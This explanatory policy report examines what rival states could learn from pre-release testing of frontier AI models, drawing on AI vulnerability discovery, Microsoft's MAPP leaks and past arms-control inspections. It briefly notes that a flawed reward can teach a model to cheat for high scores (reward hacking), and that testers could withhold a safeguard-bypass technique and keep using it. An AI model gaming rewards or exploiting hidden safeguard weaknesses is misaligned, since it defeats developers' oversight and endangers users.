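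However, a single method may not stay valuable for long. When methods improve as quickly as OpenAI's loss curve suggests, one from last spring may already be out of date. A rival would gain most from regular access to new methods, which one test is unlikely to provide.

### From o1 to R1

Sometimes the most useful thing to know about a method is that it works. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later. It published the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper on 20 January 2025, which was 130 days after the o1 preview.

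OpenAI's announcement gave several useful clues about how o1 was made. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users but published some complete examples. It also charged for the hidden tokens, so customers could see how many the model had used.

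DeepSeek already had some of what it needed, including the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, which it had published earlier in 2024. Its R1 paper described how DeepSeek used automatic checks on mathematics and programming answers as rewards, and included a section on two approaches that had failed. American companies could therefore read more about how DeepSeek had built R1 than DeepSeek had been able to read about o1.

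Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the announcement of o1 in September influenced the company, which may have begun work on reasoning long before then. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning to build R1. DeepSeek could have had a good method of its own and still saved time by using OpenAI's answers. Nothing in the public record suggests that DeepSeek saw o1 before its release.

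If DeepSeek had tested o1 three weeks early, it would have learned that long reasoning worked, and at best it might have published R1 three weeks sooner. It would probably not have learned that OpenAI had made a much better model without better pretraining, which could have helped it more. According to 机器之心, figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show that o1 and the earlier GPT-4o had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904. Yet o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A tester in 2024 could have measured how good o1 was, but could only have guessed that its pretraining was no better than GPT-4o's.

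Not every company responded as fast as DeepSeek. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in December 2026 that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. By then Anthropic had known for about a year that the method worked, and could read DeepSeek's paper for much of that time. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same speed-up arriving later. Others credit AI coding tools for Anthropic's acceleration, and the data are sparse. But if nostalgebraist is right, even a well-funded company with excellent engineers can take a long time to get the full benefit of a method it knows about.

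### Know-how that travels with people

Engineers who train large models learn from experience how to spot early that a training run is going wrong, and which small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. This tacit knowledge is probably one reason companies that know about a method can still be slow to use it well.

A model's answers reveal hardly anything unpublished about how it was made. Different training methods can produce models that behave alike, so a tester cannot infer the method from the behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models on thousands of practice tasks called reinforcement learning environments. A badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to cheat for high scores. A tester might notice the cheating, but the engineer who tracked down the faulty environment also knows what caused it and how to avoid it next time.

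The known cases of lost secrets have mostly involved people and documents. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and trade secret theft, alleging that he had taken information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Hurel and colleagues say the public details do not show whether anyone rebuilt a model from it. They also mention a contractor that left a folder publicly accessible online, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused the folder, but a reader could have learned more from it about Anthropic's choice of data than from weeks of questioning Claude.

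Know-how also moves legally when people change jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of the research laboratory Microsoft set up in China in 1998, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. American companies' joint ventures in China also significantly boosted the country's technology industry, according to Bucknall and colleagues. These exchanges lasted years, far longer than a pre-release test.

Some new kinds of testing are much closer to employment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who can examine powerful unreleased models with access similar to employees'. These posts could provide the deep access that METR wants for safety testing, but a rival state's evaluator who spent six months in one could learn which experiments had failed just by going to meetings.

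## Which findings lose their value when shared early?

A newly found software flaw loses its value fastest, because attackers can use it only until the people who run the software install a fix. A flaw that would be dangerous to reveal to a rival today may be harmless in three months. Training secrets, such as the failed experiments an embedded evaluator might hear about, can stay useful for months or years. Testing standards become more valuable as more governments adopt them.

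### How findings age

The holder in this table is whoever learns the finding first, usually the host. The ratings are rough and are based on the assumption that testers tell their government everything they learn.

| Finding | How its value changes | Holder's loss if a rival learns it early | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day vulnerability | Falls as users install the fix | High, if the holder's country uses the software | High, for days or months |
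| Weakness in a model's safeguards | Falls when the developer blocks it | Moderate | Moderate: dangerous help from an ordinary account |
| Private test questions | Collapses once developers can train on them | Moderate: the holder must write new ones | Low |
| Scores and release dates | Disappears on publication | Low | Low: usually a few weeks' warning |
| Weights and training methods | Falls slowly | High | High |
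| Weakness in widely used cryptography | Falls slowly, as organisations replace it | High | High, possibly for years |
| Incident definitions and testing standards | Rises as more people use them | Almost none | Moderate, and the holder gains too |

Sharing private test questions mostly destroys their value instead of passing it to the rival. The owner of a test like DualChem would lose a good test, and the rival would gain little more than an inflated score and some idea of what the owner fears.

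A weakness in a model's safeguards is useful until the developer finds out about it. In June 2026, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a classifier that stopped the technique Amazon had reported. But a rival's testers could leave their best technique out of their report and keep using it through a customer account after the test ends. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

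Definitions and standards, by contrast, become more useful when shared early. The incident channel planned between Washington and Beijing will be of little use unless both governments mean the same thing by "incident". They would have to agree, for example, on how much damage counts and when an AI system has "caused" it. Thurnherr thinks that safety institutes should share such definitions by default, and that agreeing on them early would make an international reporting system easier to set up.

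### From discovery to repair

Several people have to act before a software flaw stops being dangerous. The finder checks that it is real and tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a patch, and then users have to install it, which can take months if they don't realise they have the software. Someone who learns of the flaw on the first day can exploit it until users install the patch.

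People who find a software flaw have long followed a custom of publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes it sooner. If the maker takes 14 days, the details come out on about day 59. A tester who found the flaw on the first day and needed two days to build an attack would have 12 days before a fix existed. For several weeks after that, many users would still not have installed the fix.

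The patch reveals much of the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. The flaw is then less useful to a spy, whose targets probably install patches quickly, but it may be more useful to a criminal gang, which can attack thousands of slower organisations. A rival state therefore loses its exclusive advantage at about the time when the danger to everyone else is greatest.

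### Secrets about other people's software

Testing a model's chemistry skills mostly teaches testers about the model, but using it to find software flaws also teaches them secrets about outsiders' programs. In the weeks before it announced Mythos, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually strong security.

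Anthropic can decide how much to reveal about Mythos, but it can't consent on behalf of OpenBSD's developers or a hospital that runs another program on the list. An agreement between an AI company and a foreign tester could expose all of them, and most would never know the test had taken place.

Releasing the model does not make these flaws public either. Customers can use it to search for the same flaws, but they may look in different programs or give up too soon. A tester could still be exploiting a flaw long after the release of the model used to find it.

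Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published on 22 May, gave the first results from partners with early access to Mythos. In about six weeks, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

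Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which could have made a fake bank website look real. The maintainers have since fixed it.

Finding the flaws was much easier than fixing them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic put the average time to a patch at two weeks, but that presumably covers only flaws already patched. The true average is probably much longer, because the other 455 were still unpatched.

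The backlog had grown by the autumn. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and these were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

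Not all the reports went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the figure was about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it. In about September, Garrity (2026), who works for the security firm VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's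 own detailed list showed 202.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact totals. But if maintainers consider even half of such flaws serious, the backlog contains a great many that a foreign intelligence service would want. Anthropic's list of unreported flaws is itself a valuable target, and a tester working inside the company might see part of it.

For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the full description. This lets the company show later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the description is unaltered.

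A secret flaw can also lose its value if someone else happens to find it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, presumably because others had found them first. This should happen more often as other companies' models get better at finding flaws. That makes a test less valuable to a rival, because its own models might find many of the same flaws. It also means that no one can safely keep a flaw secret for long.

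### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) is the closest thing to a real trial of sharing with a rival. Since 2008 it has given makers of antivirus software and similar products details of flaws before Microsoft releases the patches, so that they can protect customers who are slow to install them. Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Before MAPP, attackers and defenders raced to work out the flaws from the patches.

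Most members get the details 24 hours ahead, and a smaller, vetted group can get them up to two weeks ahead, according to The Wire China (2025), which counted at least 19 Chinese companies among about 100 members. Like testers of an unreleased model, these companies received dangerous information for defensive use and promised to keep it confidential.

The only breach Microsoft has publicly established dates from 2012. In March that year, code demonstrating a serious Windows flaw appeared online, and Microsoft (2012) said it seemed to match information the company had given MAPP members. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and been removed from the programme. Microsoft was judging a breach of its own agreement, but it named the company and stated the breach as fact.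 It did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement. The damage was limited because customers who had installed the patch were already protected.

The evidence about the Exchange attacks of 2021 is much weaker. Microsoft gave its top tier of members details of a critical flaw in Exchange, its email server software, on about 18 February and released the patch on 2 March. Between those dates, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state greatly expanded their attacks, and eventually compromised more than 60,000 email systems. People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry told Bloomberg (reprinted by TechCentral in April 2021) that the inquiry had focused on at least two Chinese members. Microsoft would not comment on possible leaks. It sometimes puts a distinctive mark in the data it sends so that it can trace a leak, but it is unclear whether it did so that February.

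The hackers used the flaw against selected targets before they expanded the campaign. An account in Schneier (2021), *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, concluded that they knew or guessed that it would soon be worthless. If there was a leak, the main thing they learned from it may have been that time was running out. They responded by breaking into tens of thousands of servers and leaving themselves a way back in, which the patch did not remove. A release date is normally among the least sensitive things a tester could learn, but it becomes much more sensitive if an attacker can use it to work out when a weapon will stop working.

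The third case is a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated it at a hacking competition in Berlin in mid-May 2025, and Microsoft planned to release a patch on 8 July. According to The Wire China, at least three Chinese hacking groups began exploiting the flaw on 7 July. The victims included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that MAPP members had received three alerts between 24 June and 7 July.

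Several experts saw signs of a leak in the timing of the attacks and in the fact that several groups attacked at once. FDD treated Microsoft's later restrictions as apparent confirmation. But a company might restrict access because it suspects a leak or because it can't rule one out. The competition had also revealed that SharePoint had a serious weakness seven weeks before the attacks, so other skilled hackers had time to find it on their own. Microsoft confirmed only that it had "multiple working theories" about the cause, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

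Across 17 years, that makes one established breach and two serious suspicions. The true number of leaks could well be higher, because a member can pass on a flaw in a short message, and an attack that uses it looks the same as one by hackers who found the flaw themselves. A host that let a rival's testers use a flaw-finding model might likewise see an attack a month later and never learn whether the test contributed to it.

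Microsoft kept its Chinese members after the SharePoint attacks, but from July 2025 it stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members now get a general written description, and only when the patch comes out. They have lost their head start over attackers, which was usually about a day, but they can still protect their customers.

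Microsoft had reasons to keep Chinese companies in the programme. Members also report what they find, and in 2019 Microsoft named two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, among the top contributors. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese members gives the United States a better view of what China can do, though he thought China should face consequences for abusing the arrangement. The host of a model test would similarly learn something about how good the rival's testers were.

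### China's reporting rule

The main legal reason for Microsoft's new limits is a Chinese regulation that took effect on 1 September 2021. It requires companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the report must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and potential harm. The regulation also bars researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry.

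*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, traced where these reports go. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (China's foreign intelligence service) and a company that has worked for the Chinese military. The reports can therefore reach people whose job is to break into foreign networks, often before the maker has finished a patch.

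The state security ministry also runs its own flaw database, which receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical, from 151 private companies. The Wire China counted 12 of the 19 Chinese members of MAPP among those companies. Their agreements to supply the database show that they already had a regular channel to the intelligence service, but do not prove that they handed over anything Microsoft had told them in confidence.

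It is harder to establish how much the 2021 rule has helped Chinese hackers. Microsoft reported in 2022 that groups based in China were using more zero-day vulnerabilities and called this a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso found that plausible but cautioned that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The rule also has a defensive purpose, since a government can't organise repairs to flaws it doesn't know about.

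Suppose a Chinese company tests an unreleased American model and finds a serious flaw in a widely used program. If the maintainers need two weeks to write a patch, the 48-hour deadline means the Chinese government could know about the flaw for 12 days before anyone had a fix. The company would risk trouble at home if it promised the host to tell only the maintainers. In 2021, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a program that Alibaba did not make. A government institute would probably inform its own government even if no law required it.

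The United States has no equivalent rule, and researchers there generally report flaws to the maker voluntarily. But American AI companies have told the US government about dangerous findings before telling the public, so a Chinese company might have its own doubts about American testers.

### The PHP leak

Details of flaws can leak even when no rival state is officially involved. In October 2026, researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, according to The Next Web. They found two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. The details leaked one day before PHP's developers planned to announce the flaws and release patches, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

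The patches came out on 21 October. Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The public leak came too late to explain that attempt. Someone had either heard about the flaws earlier or found them independently, perhaps with the same kind of AI model the researchers had used.

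Website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell if it had worked. Many servers were running outdated versions, and attackers became much more active soon after the patches appeared, as Arghire (2026) noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of successful mass attacks.

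The known attackers had only four days before a fix existed. If a rival's testers had found the same two flaws on the first day of a three-week test, they could have had much longer, because PHP's developers would not have known about the flaws.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a more lasting kind of finding from tests of unreleased models. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), researchers at each company independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods used on the internet. The weaknesses come from the mathematics behind the methods, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards that NIST has approved, which rest on different mathematics.

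The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The government had given mixed assessments three days earlier, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. These assessments could both be right if an attack is difficult today but likely to get easier, or if only a capable government could carry it out. Outsiders cannot check because the companies have not named the affected methods.

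A weakness of this kind takes much longer to repair than a flaw in one program. A browser maker can fix its own code and send the new version to everyone. Replacing a cryptographic method requires thousands of organisations to change their software and equipment, often in coordination with the people they communicate with. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected replacing their own systems to take several more years. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and many less wealthy organisations will presumably take longer.

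Replacing the method may not protect old messages. If the weakness affects encryption, a spy who has recorded coded messages could still read them years later. If it affects only digital signatures, which prove who sent something, the danger is mainly forgery, and replacing the method would remove most of that danger. The joint statement does not make clear whether the weakness affects encryption or only signatures.

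The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates could help a rival work out which generation of models was good enough to find the weaknesses, and so whether its own models were close to that level.

By publishing a warning, the companies still revealed to other laboratories that the weaknesses exist and that a good enough model can find them. They evidently thought it more important to get people to start replacing the vulnerable systems. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

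If a rival's testers had been examining one of those models at the time, they might have found the same weaknesses, provided they had brought cryptographers and thought to ask. They would then have had a secret that could stay useful for years. The model's public release a few months later, which is usually cited as a reason not to worry, would have done little to reduce that advantage, because the public version might refuse to help and the repairs would still be far from complete.

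### Whether a rival would use the time for repairs

Supporters of early sharing can fairly reply that a rival would also use what it learned to protect itself. According to Axios, American departments responsible for the power grid and the financial system wanted Mythos for that reason, hoping it would show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. Chinese officials have hospitals and power stations to protect too. Much of the same software runs in both countries, so a flaw that a Chinese tester reports to the software's maker gets fixed for Americans as well.

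But a government can use a flaw for defence and attack at once. Suppose a program runs on 1,000 important systems in each of two countries. A government that keeps a flaw in the program secret so it can attack the other country normally leaves its own 1,000 systems open to anyone else who finds the flaw. If it has time to shield 900 of them quietly, for example by blocking suspicious traffic, only 100 remain exposed, compared with all 1,000 in the other country. Time to protect its own systems can therefore make it less risky for a government to keep the flaw secret for an attack.

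The rival can usually defend itself with the patch alone, without the flaw's details, and it gets the patch at the same time as everyone else. Microsoft's limits rely on this, since its Chinese members still hear about each flaw when they can do something about it. The government's warning about cryptography is similar, because a Chinese bank can start moving to safer methods without knowing how to break the old ones.

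This leaves out software that only the rival uses. American maintainers will never patch a control system written for Chinese power stations, and Project Glasswing's partners have no reason to examine it. To find its flaws with an American model, Chinese testers would need their own access to the model. If the model ran on the developer's computers, the testers would also have to send the system's code there, and the American developer would then hold a copy of the software and a list of its weaknesses.

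## What happened when rivals inspected each other's technology before?

Inspectors from a rival or distrusted state have often learned more than they were sent to find out. But among the best-known cases, only the United Nations inspections of Iraq provide strong public evidence that a government used inspectors as cover for spying. In two later cases, reviewers of commercial software could have concealed the flaws they found so their own spies could use them. There is no public proof that they did, but concealing a flaw leaves very little trace.

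| Case | What inspectors could examine | Known gain beyond the purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | One nuclear test at each side's site | Soviet yields and rock samples | Led to a treaty protocol in force from 1990 |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Weapons sites, factories, documents | Intercepted military communications | Collapsed in December 1998 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | Declared plants, and any other site on request | None publicly established | Continues |
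| Huawei centre in Britain, since 2010 | Source code and equipment | Insight into Huawei's British plans | Britain closed its oversight board |
| ArcSight review, 2016 | Source code, in the maker's own building | None publicly established | The new owner restricted such reviews |

### Measuring a rival's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but could not agree on how to check the size of an explosion. The Soviet side preferred distant seismometers. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two governments decided to settle the matter by letting each other's experts measure a real test at each site.

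The Americans and Soviets began with visits. In January 1988, 20 Americans spent five days at the Soviet test range at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and Soviet inspectors were due in Nevada later that month, the Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification* reported. The Nevada test followed on 17 August and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. In a statement on the day of the Nevada test, kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said the experiment was meant to help the two sides agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty. Both teams brought their own monitoring equipment to both tests, according to the James Martin Center's *Lab-to-Lab*.

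The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a long cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses down it, which reflect from the far end. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so the echoes return sooner and sooner. The echo times show how far the shock wave has travelled. To a good approximation, its distance from the bomb, R, at time t depends on the bomb's yield, W:

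R = W^(1/3) × f(t / W^(1/3))

How far the shock wave from an explosion travels in a given time depends on the rock and the yield. In the same rock, an explosion eight times as large pushes the shock wave twice as far in twice the time. Engineers who know the rock can therefore work out which yield fits their measurements.

The visitors had to learn about the rock to measure the yield properly, and this gave the Americans new information. Before the first explosion, one American said "We have never seen Soviet yields before", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The rock cores the Americans had brought home were also the first Soviet geological data they had seen.

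Such data could help analysts reinterpret tests that no American had visited. Seismologists estimate a bomb's yield from the magnitude of its seismic waves, m:

m = a + b log₁₀ W

The constant a depends on the geology of the test site, and b is about 0.75. If analysts' value for a is 0.2 too low, they will mistake a 150-kiloton test, which is at the treaty's limit, for one of about 277 kilotons. A better value would let them correct their estimates for many past tests at once. This was an intelligence gain, but the Soviet Union benefited too, because it was less likely to be falsely accused of cheating.

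Each host kept its bomb's design hidden, since the cable went into a separate hole. The Nevada explosion was also held only to demonstrate the monitors, so Soviet visitors were not watching an American weapons experiment. The later treaty protocol let the host fit a device that stopped the visitors' cables from picking up revealing electrical signals from the bomb. In its September statement, also in the Reagan Library (1988), the White House called CORRTEX effective and "nonintrusive." The White House was promoting its preferred method, but no one seems to have shown that either side learned the other's warhead designs.

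The experiment achieved its aim. The two governments agreed on a verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test that October, so neither side had much time to abuse the arrangement.

A host can also check the visitors' instruments. Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, states fly unarmed planes over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed state may inspect the plane before the flight to check that it carries only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution, or supply its own plane. Despite these protections, the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

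### Spying under cover of inspection in Iraq

The inspections of Iraq began in 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Its inspectors could question scientists, read documents, take samples and enter sites without warning. They supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, achieving much of what the Security Council wanted.

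UNSCOM had no intelligence service and borrowed most of its experts from governments. The CIA infiltrated some of its teams, and Coe and Vaynman cite this to support their theory of why states refuse inspections. From 1996, UNSCOM itself listened to the radio traffic of Iraq's security forces to learn how they moved evidence before inspectors arrived. This monitoring was arguably part of its job, but UNSCOM depended on the United States and other governments to decode and interpret what it heard.

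American newspapers reported in early 1999 that U.S. intelligence officers had hidden listening equipment in the remote camera system that UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission, used to monitor Iraqi factories. The equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications, apparently without the commission's knowledge. The Americans could not have obtained this intelligence just by looking at what Iraq had agreed to show.

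Iraq had tried to limit what inspectors saw. In 1996 it negotiated a rule that only a few of them could enter sensitive sites at first, and in 1998 it negotiated an agreement that diplomats would accompany them in eight presidential compounds. Because these rules applied only to people's movements, they gave no protection against an antenna inside monitoring equipment that Iraq had already accepted.

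The arrangement ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the security organisations that UNSCOM had been studying. Scott Ritter, a former senior inspector, said the bombing's planners had used information from the inspections. The espionage made Iraq's complaints much harder to dismiss, but it was not the only cause of the breakdown, since Iraq had stopped cooperating before newspapers published the worst details.

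Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had, a mistake that continuous inspections might have prevented. While inspectors were shut out, the United Nations replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to trade inspection findings for them.

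An AI developer has more freedom than Iraq had, since it can refuse a test or stop one. A remote tester also can't leave an antenna behind. The risk is closest to Iraq's when a tester works inside the developer's offices or installs software on its computers. Third parties also face a risk, since in Iraq one government's spying discredited everyone on the inspection teams, including people whose own countries had done nothing wrong.

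### How chemical inspectors use managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and allows inspections of the civilian industry that could make them. Its members feared that inspections might expose companies' business secrets and states' military secrets, according to a paper from Italy's IAI. *Title 22* of the US Code protects a long list of commercial information in these inspections, including chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods, and the quantities of chemicals that a plant uses or sells.

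Most inspections are routine visits to plants that a country has declared. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, check that a plant's activities match its declaration. A member that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Such an inspection may be used only to resolve questions about compliance, according to a US Department of Commerce rule.

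Challenge inspections carry the greatest risk to secrets, and the treaty deals with it through managed access, rules that let the inspected party hide what the inspection does not need. A challenge inspection would run roughly as follows:

1. The OPCW's governing council has 12 hours to stop a frivolous request, which takes a three-quarters majority.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country.
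3. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the site, while inspectors watch vehicles leaving it so that nobody can quietly remove the evidence.
4. The host must let the team inside no later than 108 hours after its arrival. By then staff may have locked away papers, logged off computers and put covers over sensitive equipment.
5. Inside, the host can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases it can admit a single inspector to a room.
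6. Inspectors may take samples, but the host can insist that they test only for chemicals relevant to the treaty.
7. If the host blocks access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object has nothing to do with chemical weapons.
8. The inspection ends within 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and the team shows the host its preliminary findings before leaving.

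The limit on samples matters because a full chemical analysis can reveal by-products and traces of catalyst, from which a competitor might work out how a plant makes its product. The OPCW's instruments can instead compare a sample with a library that contains only treaty-related chemicals, so the inspector sees whether there is a match but not what else the sample contains. The missile sensor in the 1987 treaty worked on the same principle.

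The rules also make it easier to cheat. A host with four and a half days' warning can clean a small laboratory, although traces of nerve agent are hard to remove completely. If the host covers too much equipment, the inspectors may leave with no useful answer. Some governments wanted more protection than these rules give. The American law that implements the treaty, for example, lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

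No inspector seems to have been publicly caught passing on a company's secrets, even though the OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a company might never find out how a competitor learned its recipe. The evidence also comes almost entirely from plants that expected inspectors. States have tried challenge inspections, the most intrusive procedure, only in exercises. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls the idea of requesting one "uncharted territory", and no member had done so when it was published.

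### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain began using equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, in its telephone networks in the 2000s, although it considered the company a higher risk than other suppliers. In November 2010, Britain and Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. About 40 people there study Huawei's source code, the human-readable form of its programs, and test its equipment on copies of British networks. They also check "binary equivalence", meaning that the code they read is the code that runs in the products Huawei sells.

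Huawei owns the centre and agrees its budget, but the staff need the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, leads the appointment of senior managers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, decides which products the staff examine. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young check that the centre can work independently of Huawei's headquarters. They do not check whether it is independent of GCHQ, which would worry a Chinese customer more.

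The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes 42 product evaluations in 2019, during which the number of flaws reported by reviewers rose significantly. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and badly written code that an attacker could crash. The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

Since 2012 the centre has sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected British phone companies and Huawei at the same time, which is a good safeguard against British spies keeping flaws to themselves. But if a flaw is of national importance, the centre can delay giving Huawei the full details so that the British can protect their networks first. It did this in 2019, so for a time an arm of British intelligence had the full details of a serious flaw in Huawei equipment and the company did not.

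GCHQ could have used such a flaw against networks abroad. It acknowledged in 2018 that it sometimes keeps flaws it discovers instead of reporting them. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) raised the possibility that finding such flaws was the centre's real purpose, because its staff needed such a high clearance. It offered no evidence, and a more ordinary explanation for the clearance is that the staff know the weaknesses of Britain's own phone networks. The NCSC said that, as far as it knew, the flaws found in 2019 had not been exploited in Britain, but its statement did not cover other countries.

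There were also other ways to reach Huawei's code before the centre widened access. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described an American operation that had broken into Huawei's network. British spies might therefore have learned about some of the same flaws through their closest ally, so the centre may have added less than its privileged position suggests.

The British government learned more than a list of flaws. The oversight board openly states that the centre gives it "insight into Huawei's UK strategies and product ranges". Huawei benefited too, since it kept access to the British market for years and received detailed criticism of its code. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the company fixed all the flaws the centre reported in 2020. But the board also repeatedly said in public that Huawei's engineering was poor.

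American sanctions damaged the arrangement more than spying did. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on a trade blacklist, which made it harder for the centre to buy testing tools. Further sanctions in 2020 forced Huawei to change its components. The NCSC then concluded that it could not give enough assurance about some new products, and the government told phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. Britain has since closed the oversight board and replaced it with arrangements inside government, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* shows that the company that holds the centre was still filing documents in December 2025.

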